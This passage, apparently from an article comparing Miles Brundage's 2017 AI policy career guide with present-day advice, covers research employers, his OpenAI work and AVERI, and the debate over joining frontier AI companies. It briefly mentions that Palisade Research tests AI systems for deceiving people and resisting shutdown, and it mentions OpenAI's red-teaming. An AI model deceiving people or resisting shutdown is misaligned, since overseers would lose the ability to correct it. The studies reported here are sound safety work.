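| Research nonprofits | Centre for the Governance of AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Epoch AI, Center for AI Safety, LawAI, Palisade Research, Secure AI Project, Coefficient Giving | Centre for the Governance of AI, for long-term research |
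| US government | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | None |

Only the Centre for the Governance of AI is on both 80,000 Hours' current list and the guide's list for long-term research. FHI closed in April 2024, the month Brundage published his new advice. The two Cambridge centres, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Belfer Center and the Center for a New American Security are also missing from the current list. 80,000 Hours says the list is not exhaustive, and it still recommends reports from the Center for a New American Security, so the omissions don't prove that it thinks less of these organizations.

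Most of the 14 organisations did not exist in June 2017, and many of the new ones specialise. Epoch AI tracks and forecasts trends in AI development, and Palisade Research tests whether AI systems can hack, deceive people or resist being shut down. The guide's list included many universities, but the only university centre on the current list is CSET, at Georgetown. Coefficient Giving's inclusion calls for some caution because it is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses the relationship.

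The government entries have changed more. Brundage wrote in the guide that governments were typically not at the forefront of new ideas on long-term AI policy, though this might change as AI became more relevant to security and the economy. He was unsure where in government such research would fit and suggested the White House science office and the defence and intelligence agencies. The current review includes a federal body whose job is to test the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

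### Brundage at OpenAI and after

The guide advised aspiring practitioners to prioritize the leading AI companies. Brundage joined one of them, OpenAI, in 2018 as a research scientist on its policy team. He later became head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that last role, he advised the executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence.

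Brundage says in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also drove the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. An outside researcher could have recommended both but could hardly have carried them out, so his career somewhat supports the guide's advice about companies.

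In his April 2024 advice, written while he still worked at OpenAI, Brundage described the tradeoffs between sectors. He grouped industry with government, since people in both can see the newest developments and take part in decisions. But they also have less say over what they study, find it harder to publish, and are unlikely to seem neutral. He grouped universities with civil society, where people can criticise more freely but have less money, computing power and information. He advised most people to get experience in several sectors. A few years earlier, he wrote, being on the inside had mostly meant working in industry, but governments now increasingly offered it too.

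Six months later Brundage left OpenAI for much the same reasons, announcing his departure on 23 October 2024 (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He said he had too little time for research he thought important and that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable. He also wanted to be less biased, and knew that people had grounds to question policy ideas from someone with a financial stake. He felt he had told the company most of what he thought it needed to do. He wrote that OpenAI, the other leading labs and the world were all unready for artificial general intelligence.

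Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article on Brundage's resignation, suggested that the timing might have been related to OpenAI's reported plan to restructure as a for-profit company. It quoted Brundage as saying he was concerned in 2019, when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm, because its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. But he had since come to accept the idea, and he did not list the restructuring among his reasons for leaving.

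Brundage called the post he gave up "essentially my dream job", though in April he had told readers that planning for a very specific dream job was impractical and unwise. The two remarks are reasonably consistent, because he had chosen his field around 2012, about three years before OpenAI was founded, and could not have planned for a job there.

Brundage, who had put research first in 2017, now wanted to do advocacy as well. He still thought many proposals were bad or too vague to judge, especially on international competition, but he thought some were ready and lacked only awareness or political will. For example, he wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly. The government has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is one of the employers in the table.

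In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he launched publicly on 15 January 2026. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described audits in which outsiders get secure access to a company's private information, check its claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with agreed standards. AVERI works on standards, tools and pilot projects, and on practical questions such as whether auditors should use laptops issued by the company they audit. It mostly does not plan to conduct the audits itself.

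AVERI is more independent than a team inside OpenAI, but it still has ties to the industry. Its funders include current and former employees of the leading AI companies, though no executives, and no donor provides most of its money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have offered it free use of their models.

### Should people work for AI companies?

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that working there was among the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and that in many or most cases they should do it. He argued that much depended on the company's employees and the culture they created, because regulation settled so little. He made a partial exception for policy research, which he thought was better done outside the company more often than safety and security work was.

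Some regulation has arrived since 2017, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on AI auditing, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of both laws. If the laws are weak, Brundage's argument for having careful people inside AI companies still has force.

80,000 Hours, the charity that published his guide, is now more guarded. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls a job at one of the companies building the most advanced systems "an important option to consider" and one of the best ways to gain career capital specific to AI. But it also warns that the impact is hard to assess, that employees may help speed up the development of systems that could do extreme harm, and that readers should probably avoid some roles altogether.

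In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, went much further in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He thought that shareholders, profits and fear of rivals constrained the companies' leaders, and he did not expect governments to regulate the companies adequately in time. He also warned readers about motivated reasoning, saying that for years he had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

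His letter followed several departures from Anthropic. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Shortly before, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

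People who agree that the danger is grave still disagree about whether to stay at AI companies, largely because they differ on what one person can change from inside. If competition sets the pace, as Benton and Bengio think, a careful employee can make one model safer without slowing the race. But if only the careful employees leave, the companies can carry on with fewer people who might object. Bengio's advice therefore depends a good deal on what people can achieve elsewhere. He pointed to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He was also recruiting for it, much as Brundage had for his own field in 2017, which may have biased his advice.

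The policy researchers the guide was written for have a stronger case for leaving an AI company than security staff do. A security engineer has to be inside a company to protect its systems, but policy research loses much of its value if the researcher cannot publish or outsiders do not trust them. Brundage left partly for that reason. Spending a few years in a company and then moving to an outside body, as he did, may suit policy researchers better than a whole career in either place.

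### The job market

The guide told readers they might advance very quickly because the talent pool was so small. Some who started early did, including Cullen O'Keefe and Brundage himself, who was advising OpenAI's board seven years after he wrote the guide. Two successes don't show how most early entrants fared, but people who had gained experience by the early 2020s were well placed when governments and new think tanks started hiring.

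By 2024, Brundage thought the field had too few senior researchers who could work on their own and train others, and too many junior applicants for each job that came with supervision. He still wanted a bigger field, and said the world did not have too many AI policy researchers. He said senior researchers were scarce because the field was young and experience takes years to build. Government hiring might create junior jobs, but it could also worsen the senior shortage by drawing away people who were supervising others elsewhere.

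He had no figures, called this an anecdotal impression, and guessed that nobody had looked at the data carefully. As a manager at one of the best-known AI companies, he may also have seen more junior applicants than most employers did. 80,000 Hours doesn't give a number of applicants per job either, but it calls previous research experience the most important qualification for research jobs, which puts people looking for their first one at a disadvantage.

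If Brundage was right, encouraging one more person to enter the field had less immediate effect by 2024 than in 2017, when even two or three newcomers would have enlarged it noticeably. By 2024 an employer who lost one junior applicant could usually hire another, so a newcomer's main contribution might come only years later, as a senior researcher. Brundage therefore suggested gaining experience in management or mentoring, which could help with the bottleneck. He also thought it was better to work in AI engineering or product management, or to research another topic, than to wait, since people could publish on AI policy in the meantime.

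### What to learn

In 2017 Brundage stressed reading AI papers and learning to talk like a researcher. In 2024 he still valued both, but he put most weight on an intuitive sense of what AI can do, gained by experimenting a lot with different systems. His advice probably changed because most people in 2017 could only read about the most advanced systems, while by 2024 anyone could use a chatbot. He also recommended basic coding, such as some Python and enough familiarity with the command line to install a program. He disliked the label "non-technical" because it treats a person's skills as fixed.

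Writing became more important too. The guide advised newcomers to use personal contacts to learn about unpublished ideas. The 2024 advice was to publish their own, since written work was "in some sense the currency of AI policy". Brundage suggested mixing formal papers with blog posts, book reviews and conference summaries, which bring feedback sooner and are easier to time well. He thought many policy papers failed because they came too early and were too abstract to act on, or were specific enough but arrived after the decision.

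He also told readers to have a niche, a topic they were the first or the best to tackle, while reading widely outside it. This resembles the guide's advice to know many disciplines a little and one deeply, but the depth is now in a topic rather than an academic field. His own team at OpenAI had backgrounds in law, political science, economics, philosophy and computer science, all of which the guide had recommended. He saw no single ideal profile, and no degree could assure him that someone would be useful.

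Brundage's views on experience barely changed. In 2024 he still held that reading other people's tips is no substitute for practice. He also still told people to apply readily. His 2024 advice was to "just apply", and not to take the listed requirements too literally or spend so long on the application that they missed the deadline.

### Trying it out

In 2017, Beckstead advised spending 50 to 500 hours finding out whether one could make progress alone. 80,000 Hours now advises people against putting much more time into solo research if they have had no positive feedback after "a month or so" and feel they are getting nowhere. The two recommendations are similar, since a month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is within Beckstead's range.

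The options for people who do not work well alone have changed more. Beckstead could name only one doctoral supervisor, while 80,000 Hours can suggest a fellowship or a graduate programme, because many researchers need mentors and colleagues to do their best work. It also recommends a selective course on governing advanced AI from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which takes six days full time. The 2017 guide could suggest courses on AI itself, but no comparable course on AI policy.

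80,000 Hours calls fellowships among the best ways into policy work, though many require an advanced degree. Three of the fellowships it lists were already in the 2017 guide: the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Presidential Management Fellowship. President Trump ordered an end to the last of these in February 2025, which shows how quickly such lists go out of date. The fellowships 80,000 Hours adds include the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, which place people with technical knowledge in government.
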